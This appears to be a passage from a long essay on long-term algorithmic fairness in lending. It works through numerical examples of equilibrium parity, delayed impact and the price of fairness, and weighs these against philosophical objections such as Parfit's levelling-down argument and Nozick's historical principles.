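A forecast of one round is also easier to check against experience. Liu and colleagues assume the bank knows Δ(x), but the method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) doesn't need a formula for how decisions affect people later. It works with any later effect the institution can observe and quantify, such as savings rates.

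If the bank does know Δ(x), Liu and colleagues suggest that it could maximise the disadvantaged group's gain directly, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, lending to half the group would eliminate the bank's profit from that group. A bank willing to give up half of that profit would lend to 37.5 per cent. This rule takes no account of the other group, so a rise of 15 points counts as success even if the other group gains 30. It could therefore supplement a criterion of equality but not replace one.

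### When the next round misleads

The policy that does best in the next round may do worse later. For example, if 30 per cent of a group are qualified, a policy with r = 0.8 and u = 0.25 raises that share to 41.5 per cent after one round, while a policy with r = 0.95 and u = 0.15 raises it to 39 per cent. The second policy overtakes the first in the third round and settles at 75 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the first.

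Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) prove a more general reversal in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*. In their model, a planner can help M of N people in each round. Those who get help become better off, and everyone else becomes worse off. Better-off people gain more from help and lose less without it. A "Rawlsian" planner always helps the worst off, while a "utilitarian" planner helps whoever would benefit most at the time, which in practice means the best off.

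Let f_max be the largest gain from help, and let g_min and g_max be the smallest and largest losses without it. In the long run, average welfare grows per round by

(M/N) · f_max − (1 − M/N) · g_min under the Rawlsian policy, and
(M/N) · f_max − (1 − M/N) · g_max under the utilitarian policy.

The utilitarian planner ends up helping the same M people forever, while the rest decline at the fastest possible rate. The Rawlsian planner eventually lifts everyone to a level where losses are small.

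Suppose one person in ten gets help. The worst off gain 10 with help and lose 1 without it, while the best off gain 12 with help and lose 0.5 without it. Helping one of the best off makes a difference of 12.5, compared with 11 for one of the worst off, so the utilitarian policy produces more welfare in the first round. But in the long run, average welfare grows by 0.75 per round under the Rawlsian policy and by 0.3 under the utilitarian one.

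The proof needs a "survival condition". When the limits on gains and losses are the same for everyone, it reduces to M · f_min > (N − M) · g_max, where M of the N people are helped at a time, f_min is the smallest gain from help, and g_max is the largest loss without it. The total gain from help must therefore exceed everyone else's total loss even in the worst case. Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 206 people, whose starting incomes came from a US survey. The Rawlsian policy did worse at first but took the lead after a few hundred steps. However, the planner helped only one person at a time, so the survival condition required the smallest gain from help to be more than 205 times the largest loss without it. If help is so scarce that no policy can stop people from getting worse off, the utilitarian policy does better in the long run.

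Choosing people at random achieves the same long-run growth as the Rawlsian policy, so the advantage comes from neglecting nobody rather than specifically from prioritizing the worst off. The model has no groups, and welfare grows without limit, so it doesn't test equilibrium parity. But it shows that comparing policies too early can lead to choosing the wrong one. The same can happen when policies are compared on fairness. In Rateike and colleagues' simulation, one policy had the smaller accumulated gap for about the first 40 steps, and the other had it afterward.

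### Equal gains

Lear and Zhang count what people gain along the way. Let g(x, x′) be the gain in qualification when someone moves from state x to state x′. The expected total gain over T rounds for a member of group s who starts at x is

V_s(x) = E[ Σ_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t, x_{t+1}) | x_1 = x ],

and a policy satisfies qualification gain parity if

C = E[V_a(x_1)] − E[V_b(x_1)] = 0.

This sum depends only on where people start and finish, not on the path between. Lear and Zhang require gains to add up, so going from 500 to 520 and then to 560 counts the same as going straight from 500 to 560. A group that gains 50 points in the first round therefore gets the same total as one that gains them in the hundredth.

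If the gain is the change in score, equal gains also preserve the initial gap, as in the earlier example of two groups that stayed 50 points apart.

The two groups that start at 60 and 30 per cent qualified and both settle at 66.7 per cent meet equilibrium parity. But they gain 6.7 and 36.7 points, so they fail gain parity by 30 points.

A different gain function can soften this. In their simulations, Lear and Zhang base gains on the cube of the score, since progress is harder at higher levels. A move from 7 to 8 then counts for 169 units before rescaling, and someone at 4 has to reach about 6.2 to gain as much. If both people make these gains, the gap between their scores narrows from 3 to under 2, though their cubed scores remain as far apart as before.

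#### Direct, delayed and spurious parts

Lear and Zhang's measure is more useful for diagnosis because they split it into three parts. The spurious part is what a group would gain if the bank refused everyone. The direct part is the extra gain each round's loans produce in that round. The delayed part comes from earlier loans, which have changed people's states and therefore how they would fare if refused.

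In the following example, the bank approves everyone for two rounds. Both groups start at 30 per cent qualified, with r = 0.9. A loan raises u from 0.05 to 0.25 in the advantaged group and from 0.03 to 0.13 in the disadvantaged group.

| Gain in percentage points | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 25.1 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Delayed | −2.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
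| Spurious | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| Total | 23.9 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

The delayed part is negative because more people are now qualified, and so more can lose their qualification. Most of the difference comes from what loans do at once, which suggests looking at the terms or support that come with them. The 2.6 points of spurious difference would exist even if the bank closed. (Lear and Zhang's printed formulas for the direct and delayed differences contain the advantaged group's value in a place where the disadvantaged group's belongs. The total is still correct, but the direct part would then equal the whole difference.)

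In Lear and Zhang's lending simulations, training changed the direct part more than the delayed part. They also acknowledge that their measure omits the groups' initial differences. To correct this, they add an imaginary earlier round in which both groups had the same distribution, so that the initial gap counts as an unequal gain. With this change, they report smaller Wasserstein distances between the groups than under the rival methods they tested, including F-PPO-L, a version of Hu and colleagues' method trained to reduce that distance. However, the corrected measure compares average qualification at the end, so it again ignores how the groups got there.

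### Fairness that depends on history

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two plans for giving two countries 40,000 vaccine doses each over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 every month. The totals are the same at the end, but people in B wait longer for protection under the first plan.

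Their framework separates three choices: how to measure each party's position, when to measure it, and how to combine the measurements. "Long-term fairness", in their sense, depends only on the final position. "Periodic" fairness is assessed at regular intervals, "anytime" fairness at every step, and "bounded" fairness when some condition holds, such as after every million doses.

The monthly results can be combined in several ways. Under the first vaccine plan, the gap between the countries' totals at the end of each month is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and zero doses. The last value is zero, the average is 20,000 and the worst is 40,000. If each month counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the sum is 72,200. Under the second plan, all four measures are zero. Equilibrium parity corresponds to using only the last value, with feature distributions in place of doses.

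Another choice is whether a later advantage makes up for an earlier disadvantage. If B must be compensated for its wait, ending up equal is not enough, and B must be ahead for a while. Return parity also requires a group that starts behind to lead later if the reward in each round is being qualified, so exact return parity is incompatible with a gap that shrinks steadily to zero.

A policy that responds to history needs a record of it, so Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state, such as the number of loans each group has received so far. After each decision, their learning algorithm, FairQCM, also computes what would have happened under other possible histories, so that it learns from more cases than those that occurred. In a simulated bank with a target profit margin of 10 per cent, it kept the number of loans to the two groups closer over time than the other methods did, but it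 did not equalise the groups' scores.

Such a record can grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past unfairness less weight as it recedes, which keeps the memory bounded however long the system runs. In a simple version, the memory after each round is

new memory = γ · old memory + present gap,

with γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, a gap from ten rounds ago counts for 35 per cent of its original size, and one from 50 rounds ago for about half of one per cent. This makes learning easier, but it fits badly with the aim of correcting historical disadvantage, since the oldest wrongs would soon count for almost nothing.

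### What fairness costs over time

The institution's costs also depend on the period considered. Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the largest share of its maximum profit that a bank could lose by following a fairness rule. Their rule limits the difference in mean scores between two groups. They prove that in a single round the price approaches 100 per cent as the allowed difference shrinks to zero, even when the groups are almost identical.

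An invented case shows how this can happen. Everyone repays, and each loan earns the bank 1 and adds one point to the borrower's score, up to a maximum of 600. The advantaged group makes up 99 per cent of the population, and 1 per cent of its members score 600. Everyone else, in both groups, scores 500. The means are 501 and 500, so to equalise them in one round the bank has to lend to everyone in the small group but, in the large group, only to those who already score 600 and cannot rise further. It loses about 98 per cent of that round's profit. If it lends to everyone for 100 rounds instead, all scores reach 600 and the groups become equal without the bank losing any profit.

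In both of Jabbari and Wang's long-run theorems, the bank keeps lending to people whose scores should rise, including some on whom it expects to lose money at first, until they reach the top of the scale. In one theorem, the price falls to roughly the borrowers' chance of default, which the theorem assumes to be very small. In the other, it falls to zero, but the bank observes the results of many loans before it updates a person's score. That theorem also assumes that a loan raises the expected score at every point on the scale, which, read literally, means that nobody is too risky to lend to.

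Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds with invented score distributions. The policy that invested in score growth narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, one of which maximised immediate profit. They call the reward for waiting a "patience premium", which a lender can earn if it can absorb the early losses.

The long-run price can be low even when those losses are large. Suppose fairness costs the bank 50 units early on and nothing later, and the best policy earns 5 units per round. The price is 10 per cent over 100 rounds and 1 per cent over 1,000, though the bank loses the same 50 units in both cases. Interim harm to borrowers disappears from long-run averages in the same way. Jabbari and Wang measure fairness only at the end of the period, and suggest requiring it at every step as a stronger alternative.

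### Repairing the criterion

Someone who wants to keep equilibrium parity as the goal can add conditions on the way there.

#### A deadline

The simplest addition is to require the distance between the groups to be within the tolerance by some round K and to stay there afterward. Without the second condition, a policy could pass just because the groups' paths were crossing. In the two-state model, a gap of 0.3 falls to 0.01 within 20 rounds only if r − u is at most about 0.84.

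Setting a deadline for equilibrium means choosing whose lifetimes should count. A deadline within a working life offers something to the people who are now behind, but it may rule out every policy the institution can afford. It may also favour holding the advantaged group back, if that is quicker than helping the other group forward.

#### A cap on interim harm

The second option limits how far either group may fall before equilibrium, which requires a baseline. If the baseline is the group's starting position, a cap of zero would have ruled out demographic parity in Williams and Kolter's simulation, because the white group's mean fell before both groups rose above the white group's original mean. The baseline could instead be the group's expected position under a profit-seeking bank's policy. That version resembles Liu and colleagues' test of relative harm and requires a forecast of the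 effects of a policy that nobody is using.

A cap can also make parity unreachable. In the earlier example where the groups responded differently to loans, the best equal state had 54.5 per cent of each group qualified. If the advantaged group starts at 71.4 per cent, any cap below 16.9 points rules out that state. The policy maker must then decide whether avoiding the loss matters more than equality.

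#### A discounted sum of gaps

The third option sets a limit on the total gap over time, with later rounds counting for less. If each round counts for γ times the one before, the total in the two-state model is

Σ_t γ^t · gap_t = initial gap / (1 − γ · (r − u)).

| γ | Fast system (r − u = 0.7) | Slow system (r − u = 0.98) | Permanent gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.00 | Infinite |
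| 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

The discount rate determines how much slow progress matters. With no discounting, the slow system is 15 times as bad as the fast one, while at γ = 0.8 it is about twice as bad. Discounting also makes a permanent gap look tolerable. At γ = 0.95, a five-point gap that never closes scores far better than the slow system, which reaches equality. A limit on the discounted sum therefore cannot replace equilibrium parity and has to be used alongside it.

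If the transition probabilities are known and don't depend on the groups' distributions, the linear program for finding an equal state can include all of these conditions. The program then needs a separate set of variables for each round and equations that compute each round's distribution from the previous one. The resulting policy may change from round to round. An equalizing policy works from any starting distributions, but this one depends on the groups' present distributions, so an error in measuring them can break the guarantee.

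## Judging whether equal features are the right goal

A policy can make two groups equal quickly and keep them equal, yet still serve the wrong goal. The bank in an earlier example refused every low scorer, and everyone in both groups ended up with a low score. That outcome satisfies equilibrium parity exactly, although the former high scorers were worse off and nobody gained.

### Equality at a low level

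The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, called this the Levelling Down Objection. It applies to people who believe inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, any event that removes an inequality is in one way an improvement, even if it harms some people and helps nobody. His starkest case is a society that achieves equality by blinding everyone who can see. Most egalitarians agree that this would be wrong, because they value people's welfare as well as equality, but the objection is that it would not be good in any way.

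Equilibrium parity can require something similar. In the earlier example where the groups responded differently to loans, approving everyone left 71.4 per cent of the advantaged group and 54.5 per cent of the disadvantaged group qualified. In the best equal state, 54.5 per cent of each group was qualified. The same happens in Mouzannar and colleagues' model, where a bank that complies by rejecting qualified people usually brings both groups to the lower level.

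Parfit's argument does not automatically apply to scores. He assumes a scale on which each extra unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it, but 20 more points on a credit score may matter a great deal just below a cut-off and hardly at all far above it. Lower scores in one group can also benefit the other, for example when applicants compete for a fixed number of university places. The objection applies fully only where one person's loss benefits no one, as when a bank refuses an advantaged applicant and lends the money to no one else.

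#### Adding a floor or a maximised average

An obvious reply is to require more than equality. A policy maker could add a floor, such as at least 50 per cent qualified in each group. Rateike and colleagues suggest that a government could maximise the average credit score while keeping the groups' score distributions equal. (Their printed formula for the average omits the score itself, so it has the same value under every policy. Multiplying each share by its score corrects it.)

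Both additions rule out the worst cases, including the bank that leaves everyone with a low score. But the choice is still limited to equal states. With a floor of 50 per cent, the bank in the example could choose any common level from 50 to 54.5 per cent, and would choose 54.5 if it maximised the average. The parity constraint excludes the unequal state, even though that state meets the floor and has a higher average.

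To meet the objection, the policy maker has to weigh equality against other goals instead of requiring it. With two groups of equal size, and q for the qualified share of each, one way is to maximise

(q_a + q_b) / 2 − λ · |q_a − q_b|,

where λ is the weight on equality. Lowering the better-off group by one point, with no effect on the other, costs 0.5 in the average and gains λ from the smaller gap. Levelling down is therefore never worthwhile if λ is below 0.5 and always worthwhile if it is above. For groups of different sizes, the dividing line is the better-off group's share of the population.

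The two sides of this line correspond to what Parfit calls moderate and strong egalitarianism. A strong egalitarian thinks inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody. A moderate denies this but may still reject a large total gain if it harms the worse off. In Parfit's figures, a moderate could prefer half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. The formula gives the same ranking at λ = 0.4, with values of 110, 100 and 83. At that weight, approving everyone in the lending example also scores higher, by 56.2 to 54.5.

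Parfit (2012) later argued that moderates do not escape the objection this way. They still believe that levelling down makes things better in one respect, and he thought we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about what can make an outcome better. The philosopher Larry Temkin openly accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, though worse overall. In his essay *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection can be resisted, partly because an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone. For example, it would be bad if mass murderers fared better than saints, even if this were bad for none of them. Parfit had judged the objection powerful but not decisive in his earlier lecture.

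A bank or a government does not have to settle this dispute. Moderates and their critics agree that institutions should not make one group worse off when nobody benefits, and both would reject equilibrium parity as an absolute requirement in the lending example.

#### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, there would be reason to help someone with a low score because the score is low, whether or not anyone else has a higher one.

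The most extreme version gives the worst-off group absolute priority. Parfit reads the philosopher John Rawls's "difference principle" this way, and thinks it favours raising the others once the worst-off group can rise no further. In the lending example, a bank that followed this rule would approve everyone, which raises both the disadvantaged and the advantaged group as far as they can go.

The Priority View never supports levelling down, but it also implies that a permanent gap of 17 points is not bad in itself. A defender of parity can answer that such a gap has bad effects. Parfit notes that inequality can cause conflict and envy, and can put some people in the power of others. In lending, a gap in scores also leads any later institution that selects on scores alone to select the groups at different rates. These are reasons to want equality as a means, and their strength depends on the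 case. In the lending example, the bank would have to keep treating the groups differently to keep them equal, so equality would bring only part of the benefit.

### Equal features with unequal prospects

Groups with equal feature distributions can also differ in ways that people care about. Suppose that half of each group has a low score and half a high one. In group a, 60 per cent of low scorers and 90 per cent of high scorers would repay a loan. In group b, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent. The feature distributions are identical, but 75 per cent of group a would repay and only 65 per cent of group b.

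Keeping the scores equal does not remove this difference. Suppose the bank lends to all high scorers, who drop to a low score if they default. It also lends to some low scorers, who rise to a high score if they repay and otherwise stay low. The table shows what is needed to keep each group at half high scorers and half low scorers.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 75% | 65% |
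| High scorers who fall each round | 10% | 20% |
| Low scorers who must get loans | 17% | 40% |
| Members of the group who default each round | 8% | 20% |

The score distributions are exactly equal at equilibrium, but members of group b default 2.4 times as often. Someone who defaults can lose their savings or their home, so a report that gave only the score distributions would omit the most important difference between these groups.

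Requiring equal qualification as well does not help here, because it conflicts with requiring equal features. With these repayment rates, the groups have equal shares of qualified people only if group b has 33 percentage points more high scorers than group a, for instance 83 per cent against 50. The policy maker has to choose one requirement or change the repayment rates.

The best reply is that the bank has recorded too few features. If group b's members default more because they have smaller savings, savings should be among the features. Once the record includes everything that affects repayment, people with the same features repay at the same rate in both groups, and equal joint distributions guarantee equal qualification. This makes the criterion stricter, and it requires more data. Rateike and colleagues add that even equal scores or equal chances of repaying may not give the groups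 equal access to credit, because access also depends on the policy.

#### Aiming at the hidden cause

In *Tier Balancing*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) take the objection further by requiring that a hidden factor end up independent of group membership. They call this factor a person's tier, H, and in lending they interpret it as underlying socio-economic status. It influences both the recorded features and repayment, and in their model it equals the person's chance of repaying. In the example above, the tiers are 0.6 and 0.9 in group a and 0.5 and 0.8 in group b, so the groups don't meet this requirement despite their equal scores.

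Tiers change according to

H_{t+1} = min{1, H_t · [1 + α_D · (2D_t − 1) + α_Y · (2Y_t − 1)]},

where D_t is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, Y_t is 1 if the person would repay and 0 otherwise, and α_D and α_Y set the size of each effect. With α_D = 0.1 and α_Y = 0.2, someone at 0.5 who gets a loan and repays moves to 0.65, and someone at 0.5 who would default and is refused moves to 0.35. Oddly, being able to repay raises a person's tier even if the bank refuses them.

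Tang and colleagues prove their three main results by comparing each person with a counterpart, the same person had they belonged to the other group.

- **One round is generally not enough.** Each tier can change only by one of four factors, which are 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 in the example. A person at 0.5 and a counterpart at 0.6 cannot meet in the next round, because no two of these factors have the ratio 1.2. Apart from extreme cases, such as one where everyone would repay but only one group gets loans, the tiers would have to start in exactly the right ratios.
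- **A perfect predictor widens the gap.** Suppose the bank lends to exactly those who would repay, which also satisfies equal opportunity. If the counterpart at 0.6 would repay and the person at 0.5 would not, they move to 0.78 and 0.35. The proof assumes that the one who would repay tends to have the higher tier already.
- **Treating counterparts alike can narrow the gap.** This requires that only decisions affect tiers (α_Y = 0), and that their effect be large enough. Let ρ be the number of accepted pairs divided by the number of refused pairs, among pairs where only one of the two would repay. Then ρ must be below 27/8, and α_D must lie between ρ^(1/3) − 1 and 0.5. If ρ is 2, for example, α_D must be above 0.26.

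Comparing counterparts is stricter than the criterion, which only requires the two groups to have the same distribution of tiers. Tang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but the distributions can match even if individuals would have different tiers in the other group, as long as those differences balance out. The results are therefore about closing the gap between counterparts, and a policy could in principle satisfy the criterion without closing it.

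The third result also shows that the first objection, levelling down, still applies when the target moves from scores to hidden causes. When counterparts get the same decision and only decisions matter, a refusal multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α_D, and a loan multiplies it by 1 + α_D unless the higher tier reaches the limit of 1. A bank that refused everyone would therefore shrink every gap in every round, while all tiers fell towards zero.

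In a 20-round simulation, Tang and colleagues used American credit scores from 2003 as the starting tiers and retrained a predictor of the third kind in each round. The gap between the groups shrank at first, then grew from about round 12. The simulation used invented dynamics and treated an observed score as if it were the hidden cause.

A bank applying the criterion would have the same difficulty. It can infer something about tiers from repayment, but only among the people it has accepted, and it needs a causal model to separate a person's tier from everything else that affects repayment. Tang and colleagues cite recent mathematical work showing that hidden causes can be recovered from data under certain assumptions. For most lenders, direct records of savings or income would be easier to check.

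#### Equalising the chance to improve

*Equal Improvability* is less ambitious about causes and concentrates on opportunity. It requires that, among the people a rule rejects, the same share of each group could gain acceptance with a limited effort. For a single score with a cut-off c_s for group s, and an effort worth at most δ points, the condition is that

P(x ≥ c_s − δ | x < c_s, s)

be the same for both groups.

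Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, the cut-off is 650 and δ is 30 points. The bank refuses 400 people in group a, of whom 100 are within 30 points of the cut-off, and 600 people in group b, of whom 90 are. That is 25 and 15 per cent of those refused, so the rule fails. A related criterion, bounded effort, divides by the whole group instead. It gives 10 and 9 per cent and almost passes, because group b's larger number of refusals offsets the smaller share of them who are close to the cut-off. Equal recourse relies on averages, so a few people with very low scores can dominate the result.

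The bounded-effort share is the refusal rate multiplied by the share of refused people who could improve. A rule that satisfies any two of demographic parity, bounded effort and equal improvability therefore satisfies the third. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, equal improvability requires each group's cut-off to be the same distance above its mean. This gives the groups equal selection rates, so equal improvability is then the same as demographic parity.

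The simulations tested whether the rule makes the groups' feature distributions converge over time. Only people who were refused changed their features. In three of the four starting cases, demographic parity, bounded effort, equal recourse and equal improvability all left a smaller gap between the groups than a rule that ignored fairness. Equal improvability closed the gap fastest.

This depends heavily on an assumption about effort. A refused person's score rises by 1/(distance to the cut-off + 0.25)², so someone one unit below the cut-off gains 0.64 units, while someone just below it gains nearly 16. The groups' standard deviations start between 0.5 and 2, so a gain of that size would move a person above almost everyone else. The simulation then replaces each group's distribution with a normal curve of the same mean and spread, which distributes the effect of these large gains across the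 whole group. Scores also never fall, so there is no equilibrium to test.

The researchers had firmer evidence that a bank can satisfy their criterion in a single round. On income data for 195,665 people, with education as the feature that could improve, their methods reduced the disparity between men and women from 3.1 percentage points to 0.8 or less. The error rate rose from 18.4 per cent to between 19.3 and 20 per cent.

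Equal improvability answers part of the objection, because it depends on what people could still do as well as where they stand. But it leaves out the 510 refused members of group b who are more than 30 points short. It also treats the same effort as equally demanding for everyone. In Hu and Chen's model, the same education is harder to get for members of a group with a worse reputation, so two applicants equally far from a threshold can face very different burdens. An institution could use equal improvability as a check while working toward equal features, but meeting it would not show that the groups have equal prospects.

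### How people came to hold their places

Equilibrium parity depends only on the final distribution. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to judging distributions this way. He distinguished historical principles, under which justice depends on how people came to have what they have, from patterned ones, under which it depends on whether the result fits a rule such as equality or need. As Parfit summarises the argument, most goods already belong to particular people, and we cannot tell whether a distribution is just without knowing how it arose.

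The objection is stronger for individuals than for groups. Suppose half of each group has a low score and half a high one, and that in each round the chance of rising from low to high equals the chance of falling. The distributions are the same in both groups and never change, whatever that chance is, but the chance affects how long a person with a low score is likely to keep it.

| Chance of rising or falling per round | Average stay at a low score | Low scorers who never rise in 40 rounds |
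|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 rounds | Almost none |
| 5% | 20 rounds | 13% |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 67% |
| 0% | For ever | All |

In the first row, everyone spends about half their life with a high score, while in the last row, half of each group never has one. Rateike and colleagues require that people be able to get from any score to any other. This condition rules out the last row but not the row above it, where most low scorers would still have no better score after 40 rounds.

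The two groups can even be in different rows. If people in group a have a 1 per cent chance of moving each round and people in group b have a 50 per cent chance, equilibrium parity holds, but a low score lasts 100 rounds on average in group a and only two in group b.

Whether this matters depends on what ought to be equal. Parfit distinguishes being worse off at a particular time from being worse off over a whole life. Someone who cares only about each moment will see no difference between the rows, since half the population has a low score at any time. Nagel, Rawls and many others compare whole lives, and on their view the last row is far worse than the first. A policy maker who agrees with them can compare the groups' transition probabilities as well as their distributions, and can limit how long low scorers keep a low score on average.

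That repair still ignores how each person came to have their features. Two borrowers might both have low scores, one because they defaulted after gambling and the other because their bank wrongly recorded a default. Comparing distributions or transition probabilities can't distinguish them, but only the second has a claim to a correction. An institution therefore needs accurate records and a way for people to appeal, whether or not its groups have equal feature distributions.

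Nozick's argument is weaker as a case against equilibrium parity itself. A credit score is a record that others keep as evidence about a person, and it is hard to see how anyone could be entitled to a lead over another group. His theory also allows for correcting past injustice. If the gap began when banks refused to lend to people because of their race, a historical principle could support closing it, and might support compensation beyond that. The argument does protect the bank's money, which people plainly own, so it bears most on whether anyone may force a lender to pursue equality.

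### Who should change a population

A bank that adopts equilibrium parity aims to change what a whole population will be like in later rounds, as well as to treat its applicants fairly. It may be permissible for a bank to do this with its own money, but it does not follow that the bank has a duty to do it.

Parfit distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Some think inequality is bad in itself, which gives them a reason to reduce it wherever they can, however it arose. Others object only to unjust treatment, and may hold an institution responsible only for inequalities it caused. Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. On the first view, we have a reason to redistribute them, but on some versions of the second we do not, because nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

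The narrower view would make a bank responsible only for the part of a gap that it caused. In the earlier example based on Lear and Zhang's method, the advantaged group gained 13.1 points more than the other group, and the bank's loans accounted for 10.5 of those points. The bank would have to offset only those 10.5 points under the narrower view, whereas equilibrium parity requires it to offset everything that keeps the groups apart, including schools, inheritance and employers.

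This can be expensive. In the case where 75 and 65 per cent would repay, suppose the bank again gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. If it holds both groups at half and half, it earns 0.17 per member of group a and loses 0.30 per member of group b in each round. Its owners would pay for a problem they may not have caused, or other borrowers would pay through higher interest. Borrowers in group b would also be harmed, since a fifth of the group defaults in every round.

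A duty on each lender therefore seems hard to defend when most of the gap comes from elsewhere. The case is stronger for a public body, which can spread the cost over all taxpayers and has some authority to decide what a population should be like. Rateike and colleagues suggest goals that reflect this division: a bank maximises profit, a non-profit lender only has to cover its costs, and a government tries to reduce defaults or widen access to credit. They also recommend involving affected communities in setting the goals, which matters more for a plan lasting decades than for a single decision.

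In their model, Hu and Chen place the duty on employers, but they do not claim a hiring rule is the only way to reach equality. They also mention public subsidies for childhood education in poor areas and company recruitment through historically black colleges, and they leave comparing the costs to later work.

### Differences that reflect choices

Some gaps may result from choices that an institution should respect. Suppose a religious community avoids loans that charge interest. Its members will have short credit histories and low scores, and a bank could equalise the scores only by persuading them to take loans that conflict with their beliefs. The bank would do better to consider other evidence, such as rent payments, or to leave the gap alone.

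Parfit orders causes of inequality from pure luck to choice. For credit, the series might start with an inheritance, continue with the local economy and inborn talent, and end with how hard people work and what they decide to do. With each step, it becomes harder to call the inequality arbitrary. He reports that most egalitarians do not object to inequalities that result from choice, which is why some argue for equal opportunity for well-being instead of equal well-being.

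Hu and Chen's reply assumes that the groups do not differ fundamentally. People within each group vary in ability and make different decisions. But if two large groups have the same mix of people and face the same conditions, about the same share of each will make any given decision. A lasting gap between them is then evidence that their conditions differ. Hu and Chen describe workers' investments in education as "choices rather than givens", meaning that these choices respond to costs and rewards that society has made unequal.

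The earlier example of noisy hiring tests shows how this can happen. The groups had the same spread of qualification costs, but fewer members of one group chose to qualify because employers rewarded them less for it.

This reply also shows an advantage of comparing groups. Requiring individuals to have equal features would override every choice that affects a score. Equilibrium parity lets individuals have any score, and is violated only if group membership makes some scores more common.

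But the premise is an assumption of the model, and its plausibility depends on the groups. It is a reasonable starting point for race, but it fails for the religious community, whose members share a belief that affects borrowing. It also fails for age. One of the data sets used to test *Equal Improvability* divides borrowers at age thirty, and younger people will normally have shorter credit histories under any policy. They will also join the older group in time, so a gap between the age groups can be permanent even if everyone has the same prospects over a lifetime.

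Even where the premise holds, it does not justify full equality of features. Parfit warns that showing an advantage to be unjustified does not show that equality should replace it. A utilitarian could agree that nobody deserves a better start and still distribute loans to produce the largest total benefit. The premise also does not determine which institution should act. If one group has lower scores because its schools are worse, a bank that offsets the difference with easier loans does not improve the schools, and the next generation of applicants will have the same disadvantage.
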